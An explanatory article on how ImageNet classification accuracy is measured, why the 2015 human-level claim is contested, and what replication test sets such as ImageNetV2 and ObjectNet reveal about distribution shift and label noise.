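# ImageNet, ObjectNet and the gap between benchmark accuracy and real-world object recognition

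## What ImageNet accuracy measures and how the human-level claim arose

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Since the early 2010s, a subset covering 1,000 object classes has been the standard test for computer programs that name what a photograph shows. Researchers train such a program, called a model, on about 1.3 million of these photographs and then count how often it gives the right name for new ones. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, reported a system that made fewer mistakes on this test than a person had. Many claims that computers see as well as people go back to that comparison and the higher scores that followed.

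### The images and their labels

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they built the test for a yearly competition that began in 2010. ImageNet as a whole sorts more than 14 million photographs under 21,841 entries of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. The organisers picked 1,000 of these entries as classes. No class contains another, so the list cannot include both "dog" and a particular breed of dog. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list now has 120 breeds.

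The organisers found photographs for each class by entering its WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the organisers added queries with a broader word attached ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw batches of these images beside a definition of the class and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers judged each image independently, and it went into the dataset only if a convincing majority approved. Harder classes required more votes, so an image might need five votes for "Burmese cat" but fewer for "cat".

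Workers who labeled ImageNet were shown photographs returned by a search for a term such as "monitor" and asked only whether each one contained a monitor. They never chose among the thousand classes. This was a reasonable shortcut, because a direct choice among 1,000 names would have been unworkable with a simple interface, as Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) note in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. Each label is therefore the search term that found the photograph, confirmed by a crowd, and may not name the most prominent object. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images and found five errors, which they report as 99.7% precision. That figure measures how often the named object is present, but not how many objects from the other classes are also in the image.

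The competition data since 2012 consist of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The organisers collected the validation and test images by the same method as the training images and split them at random. They published the validation labels but kept the test labels secret, so a team that wanted a test score had to send its predictions to the organisers' server. Anyone can compute a validation score themselves, as often as they like. He and colleagues (2015) already used the validation set for everything except their final result. The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the validation set became the usual test set by default. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that accuracy on it is still the most commonly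 reported number in visual recognition.

Developers ordinarily use a validation set to compare designs, then test the final design on images they have not used before, but with ImageNet the same 50,000 photographs are used for both.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

One validation image shows a desk and is labelled "computer mouse". Volkov and colleagues list other classes, out of ImageNet's thousand, that appear in the image, including desk, computer keyboard, space bar, cellular telephone and T-shirt. A model might rank "computer keyboard" first, "desk" second and "computer mouse" third.

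Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's single best guess equals the stored label. By that measure the model has failed on the desk photograph, although there is a keyboard in plain view. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the stored label is among the model's five best guesses, and by that measure the model has succeeded. Papers often give the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. For $N$ images, where image $i$ has stored label $C_i$ and the model's guesses are $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$, the top-5 error is

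$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

with $d = 0$ when a guess matches the label and $d = 1$ when it does not. The minimum means that one match among the five is enough.

Russakovsky and colleagues allowed five guesses because each image has only one label. If a photograph contains a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry", nothing in the image shows which fruit the model should name. They also tried a "hierarchical" error that penalizes confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error all ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the competition used top-5 alone.

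The choice between top-1 and top-5 accuracy hardly mattered for ranking models, but it matters a lot for judging how good a model is. On the validation images, the best single network in He and colleagues' paper had a top-5 accuracy of 94.3% and a top-1 accuracy of 78.4%. The human-level claim of 2015 concerns top-5 error, while nearly all the scores that researchers quote today are top-1, so the two can't be compared directly.

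### Scores from AlexNet to the present

The winning entry of 2010, which relied on hand-designed image features, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error of 16.4%. It was a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple units whose connection strengths adjust during training, and its margin of victory turned the field towards such networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the errors of later winners as 6.7% for GoogLeNet in 2014, 3.57% for ResNet in 2015 and 2.25% for SENet in 2017.

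Top-1 accuracy had more room to improve. *MAPS* (2026) lists 56.5% for AlexNet, 76.1% for a 50-layer ResNet and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a later design, all trained only on the 1,000-class images. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% under the same restriction. Models first trained on much larger collections do better. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on captioned images and then on ImageNet, reaching 91.1%, 0.1 percentage points above the 2022 record. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record of 89.3% for a method that takes less compute because it freezes the network and trains only a final layer on ImageNet.

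The highest accuracy has barely changed since. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues tested ten models after excluding images that show none of the thousand classes. The best model, EVA-02, scored 91.33% against the original labels. Newer and more general models do not necessarily score higher. GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts pictures and answers in words, scored 72.54% on the same images.

### The 2015 claim

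Kaiming He and colleagues put the claim in their subtitle, "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". They introduced a unit that passes on a learned fraction of any negative input, where the usual unit outputs zero, and a rule for setting the initial connection strengths so that signals neither explode nor die out across many layers. Six of the resulting networks, combined, had a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 secret test images. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated the human top-5 error at 5.1% from one trained annotator's answers on 1,500 of those images.

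The gap is 0.16 percentage points, or two or three photographs out of 1,500. Beating the human figure also took a combination of six networks, since the best single network had a higher error than the human, at 5.71% on the validation set.

The 4.94% top-5 error rate is an average, and the rate varied widely between classes. The system made no top-5 errors in more than a hundred classes, but it missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the errors to small objects, several objects in one picture, and classes whose members look very different from one another.

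He and colleagues wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The test rewards fine distinctions. Most people can see that a komondor is a dog and a coucal is a bird, but few can name either. On everyday categories, such as the 20 classes of an older benchmark called PASCAL VOC, they said that machines still made obvious mistakes on images that people find trivial. Later the same year, ResNet's 3.57% error rate greatly widened the margin over the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with being the first to surpass that figure, and adds that people sometimes call such performance "super-human".

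Russakovsky and colleagues use "object recognition" for two different tasks. In image classification, a model names what is in the picture and need not say where it is. In object detection, it must draw a box around every instance of every listed class. The competition accepted a box if the area it shared with the annotator's box was at least half of the total area the two covered, with some leniency for tiny objects, and it penalised missed objects, duplicates and false alarms. Detection is harder and had its own contest with 200 classes. The 2015 claim and the argument over human-level recognition are about classification, and a system that matches people at classification may still be poor at finding every cup on a crowded table.

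### Dataset bias and distribution shift

The labelled object fills 35.8% of an ImageNet photograph on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. People took most of ImageNet's pictures to show something, then posted them online with words that a search engine could match. Researchers were already asking whether success on such pictures carries over to others before deep networks arrived.

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested whether image collections are fair samples of the visual world, using a game called Name That Dataset. The task was to identify which of twelve popular collections, including ImageNet, a picture came from. This would be impossible if each collection were a fair sample. Most people in Torralba and Efros's laboratories got more than 75% right when matching sets of especially typical pictures to their sources. A simple classifier trained on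 1,000 random images per collection got 39% right, where guessing would give 8%. On pictures cropped to show only cars, drawn from five collections, the classifier still got 61% right, where guessing would give 20%. Side views were overrepresented in Caltech-101, and racing cars in ImageNet.

Torralba and Efros also tested whether the differences between datasets affect performance, by training classifiers on one collection and testing them on others. They scored the results by average precision, which rises towards 100 as a classifier ranks the pictures containing the object above the rest. For cars, the average over six collections was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. A classifier trained on ImageNet's cars scored 57.4 on ImageNet and averaged 34.4 on the other collections.

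The results for the person category complicate this. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find pictures containing a person scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other collections, because some of them were easier. A change in score between two test sets therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the new images are and how hard they are, and any study that tests a model on new photographs has to separate the two effects.

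Those earlier tests used small collections and hand-designed features, but the problem persists with bigger datasets and modern networks. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with modern networks and three collections of millions of web images. The network named the right source 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When ImageNet replaced one of the three, the figure rose to 92.7%. As a control, they split a single dataset into arbitrary parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could only memorise individual images, as expected if there is no real difference to learn.

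It is less clear what the networks pick up on. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) points to image resolution: collections differ in the sizes of their originals, and shrinking them all to one size can leave faint traces that a network may exploit. I would not expect that to be the whole story, 

since Liu and He found that the features a network learns in this game also help it to classify objects, which resizing traces would hardly do. Either way, a high score in the game proves only that the collections differ. The evidence that such differences can hurt comes from the cross-dataset tests.

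A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is tested on. For example, a model might be trained on web photographs and tested on pictures from a robot's camera, or trained on racing cars and tested on parked ones. Volkov and colleagues list a shift between ImageNet's training and validation images among the dataset's known flaws, even though the organisers gathered the validation images as an additional batch by the same method. Pictures from daily life, which are not collected by that method, can differ from the training images much more.

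### Three doubts about the claim

Models may score lower on new images than on ImageNet's own test images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two possible reasons. Researchers have spent years choosing designs by their results on the same 50,000 photographs, so they may have settled on models that happen to suit those photographs, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. The models may also depend on details of how the dataset was made that should be irrelevant, such as which workers approved the pictures. New photographs can test for both problems, provided they are no harder than the old ones.

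ImageNet's labels also raise doubts about top-1 accuracy. When the stored label is wrong, or is only one of several right answers, the metric counts other sensible answers as errors and rewards a model for predicting the stored label. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the labels are incorrect, which is higher than the best models' total error rate.

The human comparison may also have been unfair. The 5.1% error rate came from one person choosing from a list of a thousand class names, many of them breeds and species. An error can mean that the person could not see what was in the picture, or only that they did not know its ImageNet label.

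## New test images collected by ImageNet's own recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether models had merely adapted to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They collected 10,000 new images by the same procedure and ran the same models on them. Top-1 accuracy on this new test set, now called ImageNetV2, was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original images. Researchers have disputed the cause ever since, but much of the drop seems to come from how the team chose the new images.

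### How Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2

The team replicated the validation set because researchers use it to tune and score their models. Its public labels also let the team compare old and new images class by class, and nearly all its photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

For each class they searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym and kept photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, the year after the last release of the competition data. They avoided ImageNet's own period because ImageNet might already have used up the good pictures from those years, and near-copies of its images might have slipped into the new set. The drawback was that what people photograph might have changed over time. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet, and so favour pictures that such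 models already recognise. When a class yielded too few pictures, they widened the query as ImageNet's makers had done, or searched a second year. In total they collected 208,145 candidate images.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 images and ticked the ones that contained the object, much as ImageNet's original workers had. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the class in question and three from a similar class. ImageNet's makers never published the vote thresholds they used for each class, and the team could not bring back the workers of 2010 to 2012, but hiding old images in the grids at least let the same workers judge both sets.

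Selection frequencies differ a lot between classes. Images of African elephants tend to score between 0.8 and 1.0, while workers often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. The team therefore matched the two sets class by class. They sorted the old images of a class into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. When a bin ran out, they drew from the next higher one. This makes the test slightly easier, but it affected only 0.8% of the images.

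Finally, they removed near-duplicates and looked at every image themselves, replacing the bad ones and repeating the process until nothing needed changing. This took 33 rounds, and they ran no models on the images until they had finished. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the finished set and 0.71 for the old images, so by that measure the new images were no harder.

### Three possible sources of a drop

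Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test set $S$ and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one, $S'$. Each set is a sample from a much larger supply of images that the same procedure could have produced. Call these supplies $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$, and let $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ be the error rates that the model would have on all of the images in each. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

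$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. The adaptivity gap is the part caused by researchers tuning their models on these particular 50,000 images. The distribution gap arises if the new procedure produces a different kind of image from the old one. The generalisation gap is due to chance, since a sample of 10,000 images might happen to contain a larger share of difficult ones than its source.

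The drop in accuracy on the new images is too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about 1 percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most about 2 points.

The adaptivity and distribution gaps are harder to tell apart, because a single model's drop could come from either one. The team therefore tested many models from different years. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the old images, so any inflation from tuning should be largest in their scores. In the extreme case, scores on the old images would rise from year to year while scores on the new images did not improve. A change in the kind of image should instead affect old and recent models in much the same way.

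### The drop and the fitted line

Recht and colleagues ran more than sixty models on both sets. They ranged from Fisher vectors, a method with hand-designed features that predates deep networks on this test, to the best networks of 2018. The models' new scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19. For ResNet-152, a 152-layer network with an original accuracy of 78.3%, the line gives $1.11 \times 78.3 - 20.2 = 66.7\%$, and the measured figure was 67.0%. The table applies the same formula to four other models.

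| Model | Original top-1 (%) | New top-1 (%) | Drop (points) | New top-1 by the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 71.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 66.7 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 62.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 |

The ranking hardly changed. On both sets, ResNet-152 came 21st and AlexNet 64th, while PNASNet dropped from first to third. Top-5 accuracy fell too, from 96% to 90% for the best model, so a network from 2018 did about as well on the new images as the best entries of 2013 and 2014 had on the old ones.

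PNASNet led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. If the progress since AlexNet had consisted of fitting the old images, PNASNet would have done little better than AlexNet on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop and that the distribution gap is the most likely one. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes that takes little compute to experiment on and has probably been used for even more tuning. Accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points, and the best models again lost the least.

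A slope above 1 seems to mean that better models cope better with the new images, but it may only reflect the scale. The straight line fails for Fisher vectors, where it is more than 5 points too low. The team got a better fit by converting each accuracy $\alpha$ to $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They also gave a simple model of why this might work. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $\tau$, that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a model with skill $s$ gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

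$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ falls by the same amount for every model. The five models in the table come close to this, with falls between 0.31 and 0.36. An equal fall on this scale is a smaller drop in percentage points near the top than around 50%, because a highly accurate model gets most images right by a comfortable margin. The steeper line is therefore roughly what we would expect if difficulty had increased equally for every model.

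PNASNet fell slightly further on this scale than AlexNet. If it had fallen only as far, it would have scored about 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Tuning could explain that difference of about 1.5 points, but the difference is a small part of PNASNet's drop of nearly 11 points.

Another experiment suggests that models were not specially fitted to the validation images. Recht and colleagues set aside five batches of 50,000 training images and, for each batch, trained a 50-layer ResNet on the remaining data plus the validation set. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out batches was between 92.55% and 92.62%, about the same as the 92.5% on the validation images, while accuracy on the new images was 84.7%. Models specially fitted to the validation images would be expected to do worse on the held-out batches. The test isn't perfect, since researchers also tune their designs to train well on the training images.

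The comparison between models cannot detect overfitting that affects every model's accuracy by the same amount. Testing for that would require images from the original collection that had stayed hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They suggest that future dataset makers hold back such a set.

### How the choice of images changes the score

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets, with easier images, from the same pool of candidates. They drew images for one set at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and filled the other with the ten images per class that had the highest selection frequency. They checked the labels of all three sets by hand.

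| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 (points) | Average change in top-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The average score thus changes by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled Flickr photographs go into the test. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and some small networks designed to match it. The team could also have built a harder set than ImageNetV2 from images that most workers still ticked. A model's accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how strict ImageNet's makers were about which pictures to keep.

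The old images in the table had an average selection frequency of 0.71, lower than any of the three new sets. If selection frequency measured difficulty equally well for old and new images, models should have scored slightly higher on even the matched set than on the original, but they scored lower.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate their explanation with coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. No analysis of those flips can distinguish these coins from the rigged ones. But if the person flips the selected fair coins ten more times, about half the results will be tails.

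Recht and colleagues did something similar with images. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it, and ten workers give only a rough estimate. The Flickr candidates were raw search results, many of them poor, so a high estimate for one of them was likely to be luck. ImageNet's makers had already selected the old validation images by vote, so a similar estimate for one of those was less likely to be luck. Pairing old and new images with equal estimates therefore tends to match a good old image with a somewhat worse new one, even though each image's estimate is right on average.

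Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simplified case where the true selection frequencies follow Beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The mean of $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In this case, the Flickr candidates follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, the old images follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$, which is shifted toward higher frequencies, and $n$ workers judge each image.

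With perfect measurement, the right way to match the sets would be to accept a candidate with true frequency $s$ at a rate proportional to $s$. But the researcher sees only the number of ticks, $k$, and has to accept candidates according to how common that number is among old images relative to candidates. In this model that ratio is proportional to $k + \alpha$. An image with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ ticks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to $ns + \alpha$. The added $\alpha$ is what lets in too many poor images. The accepted images then follow a mixture of the two curves:

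$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

Take $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers. The old images have a mean selection frequency of $3/5 = 0.6$ and the candidates a mean of 0.5. The weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the supposedly matched set has a mean of

$$\tfrac{10}{14} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{4}{14} \times 0.5 = 0.571$$

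instead of 0.6. The ten workers' own readings would still average 0.6, because the researcher chose the images to make them do so. A candidate that no worker would ever tick should never get in, yet here it gets in at a sixth of the rate of one that every worker would tick (2 against 12), as the match for an old image that all ten workers happened to pass over. With 40 workers the mean rises to 0.591. More workers shrink the bias, but no finite number removes it.

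### The corrected drop

To check whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues showed each of its images, and each of a subset of the old ones, to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. By this measure, the new set was 4.5 points harder than the original, although it had earlier looked 2 points easier.

Both figures are well above the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. Engstrom's team paid workers more, admitted only those with a good record and put more genuine examples of the class into each grid. The workers did not know which set an image came from, so these changes should have raised both figures about equally. The team also found the bias in Recht's original data. They repeated the matching with five workers' votes per image and kept the remaining votes for checking. The matched images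 had an average selection frequency of 0.71 on the votes used for matching but 0.69 on the others. Matching with five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were causing part of the drop.

The team then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. The simplest method used the 40-worker readings uncorrected and gave more weight to new images that many workers had ticked. This cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but the readings were still somewhat noisy, so some of the bias remained. The jackknife, a standard technique for estimating bias by recalculating the result with each worker left out in turn, reduced the drop to 4.6. For their final estimate, they fitted curves to the true selection frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each frequency,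 accounting for the noise. This left a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so the mismatch in selection frequency accounts for about 8.1 of the original 11.7.

The true remainder could be smaller still. Some workers tick more readily than others whatever the picture shows, and the calculation ignores this noise. Two groups of workers, several years apart, also approved the old images, while only one group approved the new ones. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what counts as a throne, for example, the old images would be more reliable examples.

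None of this brings back the suspicion of overfitting. After the correction, the line relating new to old accuracy has a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09, so a model that scores one point higher on the old images still scores about one point higher on the new ones. The correction does remove the evidence that accuracy drops less for better models.

It also doesn't show that the models are as reliable as their original scores suggest. They do worse on photographs that fewer crowd workers associate with the label, but those photographs aren't necessarily hard for someone who knows the classes. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label images from both sets, and each person's two scores were within a point of each other. The difference in difficulty that Engstrom and colleagues measured is real, but it seems to affect the models much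 more than it affects trained people.

### Images with several valid labels

Another possible explanation is that more of the new images show several of the thousand classes at once, so top-1 accuracy counts sensible answers as errors more often.

In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 to find out how common such images are. They used a strong model, EVA-02, to propose 20 labels for each image, and two people ticked all those that applied. A more experienced annotator revised the result for the 6,425 of 10,000 images where the two disagreed or left out the original label. The final labels showed that 47.88% of the images had at least two valid labels, while for 1.29% none of the 20 proposed labels was valid.

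A second paper, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), used these labels to compare 315 models on the old and new images. Top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. The paper also measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a model's best guess as correct if it matches any label that reviewers accept for the image. By that measure, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and it was less than 1 point for 78 models. The paper concluded that networks do at least as well on the new images as on the old, but its figures don't fully support this, because some models still lost several points.

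A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the old and new images were labelled differently. For the old images, Anzaku and colleagues used labels collected by Beyer and colleagues, which give only about 16% of the images more than one label. Those annotators chose from about eight proposals per image, compared with 20 for the new images, and no experienced annotators added missed labels in a second stage. Some of the difference between 16% and the new set's 48% must come from the procedure. A model is more likely to match one of an image's labels when there are more of them, so more generous labelling of the new set would by itself make the drop in accuracy look smaller.

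Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people label both sets. Anzaku and colleagues themselves report that Shankar's team found multiple valid labels in 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new, in samples of 1,000 each. This difference is much smaller, though it is unclear which of the three new test sets the new images came from.

For the accuracy comparison, Shankar's reviewers judged every distinct top guess that 72 models made on about 40,000 old and new images. All the models still did worse on the new images, by 5 to 8 points. The multi-label accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. The best model, which was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. Each of these figures comes from about 1,000 images and could be off by 2 or 3 points, but the drop is unlikely to be chance because it appears in every model.

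Counting every valid label therefore seems to remove perhaps half of the drop, but not nearly all of it. This can't be added to Engstrom's correction, because together they would explain more than the whole drop. The two corrections probably overlap, because a cluttered picture in which the labelled object is easy to miss may both get fewer ticks from workers and have other valid labels.

### Which photographs the recipe leaves out

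ImageNetV2 gives good evidence that a decade of tuning on the same 50,000 photographs produced real progress. Models rank in almost the same order by accuracy on new images of the same kind as they do on the old ones.

Like the old photographs, the new ones were posted online and found by searching for a name. The new set was not meant to test how models do on other kinds of image. In the final review, the team also removed pictures that were blurry or unclear, that showed the object very small or mostly hidden, or that looked too different from the old validation images. At one stage, about half of the new pictures for "great white shark" showed museum models or statues. The old set had fewer of these, so the team replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. Over all the rounds, this reviewing raised the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet on the new set by about 4 percentage points.

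These decisions were sensible for a replication, since an obvious difference, such as too many photographs of plastic sharks, would have made any drop in accuracy uninteresting. But they also removed many of the pictures that a camera in a home or on a robot would take, where objects are often half hidden, far away or at odd angles. A model could score the same on both sets of Flickr photographs and still fail on the kinds of pictures that were removed.

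## ObjectNet: photographs with background, viewpoint and rotation assigned at random

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), a group from MIT and IBM, built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes instead of collecting pictures from the web. A computer randomly chose the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. Models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random assignment, but their evidence for that cause is much weaker than their evidence for the drop itself.

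### Why a control matters

*Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) points out that few people post photographs of a plate in a messy bedroom or a chair lying on its side. The surroundings in web photographs therefore help to identify the object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which networks could still predict the class with the object removed from the picture.

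Suppose a test has equal numbers of plates and pillows, with 90% of the plates in kitchens and 90% of the pillows in bedrooms. A model that uses only the room to classify each photograph will get 90% right without recognising either object. If a coin toss decides the room for each photograph, the same model will get 50%.

A control, in the sense used here, is a property of the photograph that the experimenter assigns at random so that it cannot reveal the label. With four rooms, every class has the same chance of 1/4 of appearing in each, and Bayes' rule gives

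$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{room}) = \frac{P(\text{room}\mid\text{class})\,P(\text{class})}{P(\text{room})} = \frac{\tfrac14\,P(\text{class})}{\tfrac14} = P(\text{class})$$

Because ObjectNet assigns backgrounds at random, the room in a photograph gives no information about the object's class. A model therefore loses accuracy if it relies on the room to identify a plate instead of recognising the plate itself.

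Random assignment also allows fair comparisons between conditions, because it evens out other differences between the photographs. If photographers chose the room themselves, kitchen pictures might differ from bedroom pictures in the kinds of object they show or in how carefully people took them.

Computer-generated scenes offer the same control, but Barbu and colleagues note that simulated images are much easier for models than real ones. Other projects had asked people to record new material at home without telling them how to arrange it, and people chose whatever was convenient.

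### How workers took the photographs

The team began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 as unsuitable, for instance because people could not easily move them (beds), could not handle them safely (fire alarms) or disagreed about what they were (armbands). They dropped another 52 that too few people owned, such as golf clubs. This left 313 classes, 113 of which are also among ImageNet's 1,000. An ImageNet model can be scored without further training only on these 113 overlap classes.

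Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten object names at a time and picked one they had at home, or asked for ten more. The system offered rarer objects more often, because workers would otherwise have photographed mostly mugs and pens. The finished dataset averages about 160 images per class, with a standard deviation of 44.

The worker then moved to a phone, where the app gave these instructions:

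1. It described the object in one to four words. It showed no example picture, since an example would have steered people towards one kind of chair or kettle. Forks and spoons were the exceptions, with rough sketches, because people could not agree on which face was which.
2. It named one of four rooms: kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom.
3. It displayed a rectangular box with labels on the relevant faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's usual position into one of 50 rotations, spread roughly evenly over all directions.
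4. It asked for one of three viewpoints: from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees.
5. It laid the box over the live camera image in its final position, and the worker lined the object up with it.

Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. They had no instructions for keeping objects in unstable positions, such as a chair on its edge, so some propped the objects up and others held them. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and workers earned an average of 10 dollars an hour.

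In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 after checking every submission by hand. Of the submissions, 23% showed the object on a screen and came from people who did not own it. The team removed these partly because models recognize the objects in them very easily. Another 20% came from shared workplaces where many workers would have photographed objects against the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some photographs had more than one of these faults.

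ObjectNet's images were checked more permissively than ImageNet's, which matters for the scores. ImageNet included an image only if enough annotators agreed that it showed the object, and Recht's replication imitated that filter. Barbu and colleagues told their checkers to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so that hard pictures would survive. They could do this because they knew what each worker had been asked to photograph. Workers also tended to do either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, which made it easier to trust a puzzling picture from a reliable worker.

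ObjectNet has no training set. When training and test images come from one collection, as ImageNet's do, they can share regularities that a large model detects but a person misses. ObjectNet's licence also forbids adjusting a model's parameters on its images for any reason. Every image has a one-pixel red border, which testers must remove before running a model. Anyone who posts an image online must leave the border on so that researchers can spot ObjectNet images in training collections. Such overlap had been found before, between ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs.

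### The size of the drop

Barbu and colleagues tested six models trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). On the 113 classes that the two datasets share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the drop was about the same for top-1 and top-5 accuracy. The choice of classes does not explain the drop, because the comparison uses the same classes for both datasets, and these are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class.

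ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. Its accuracy on individual classes ranged from 60–80% for plungers, safety pins and drills to under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates.

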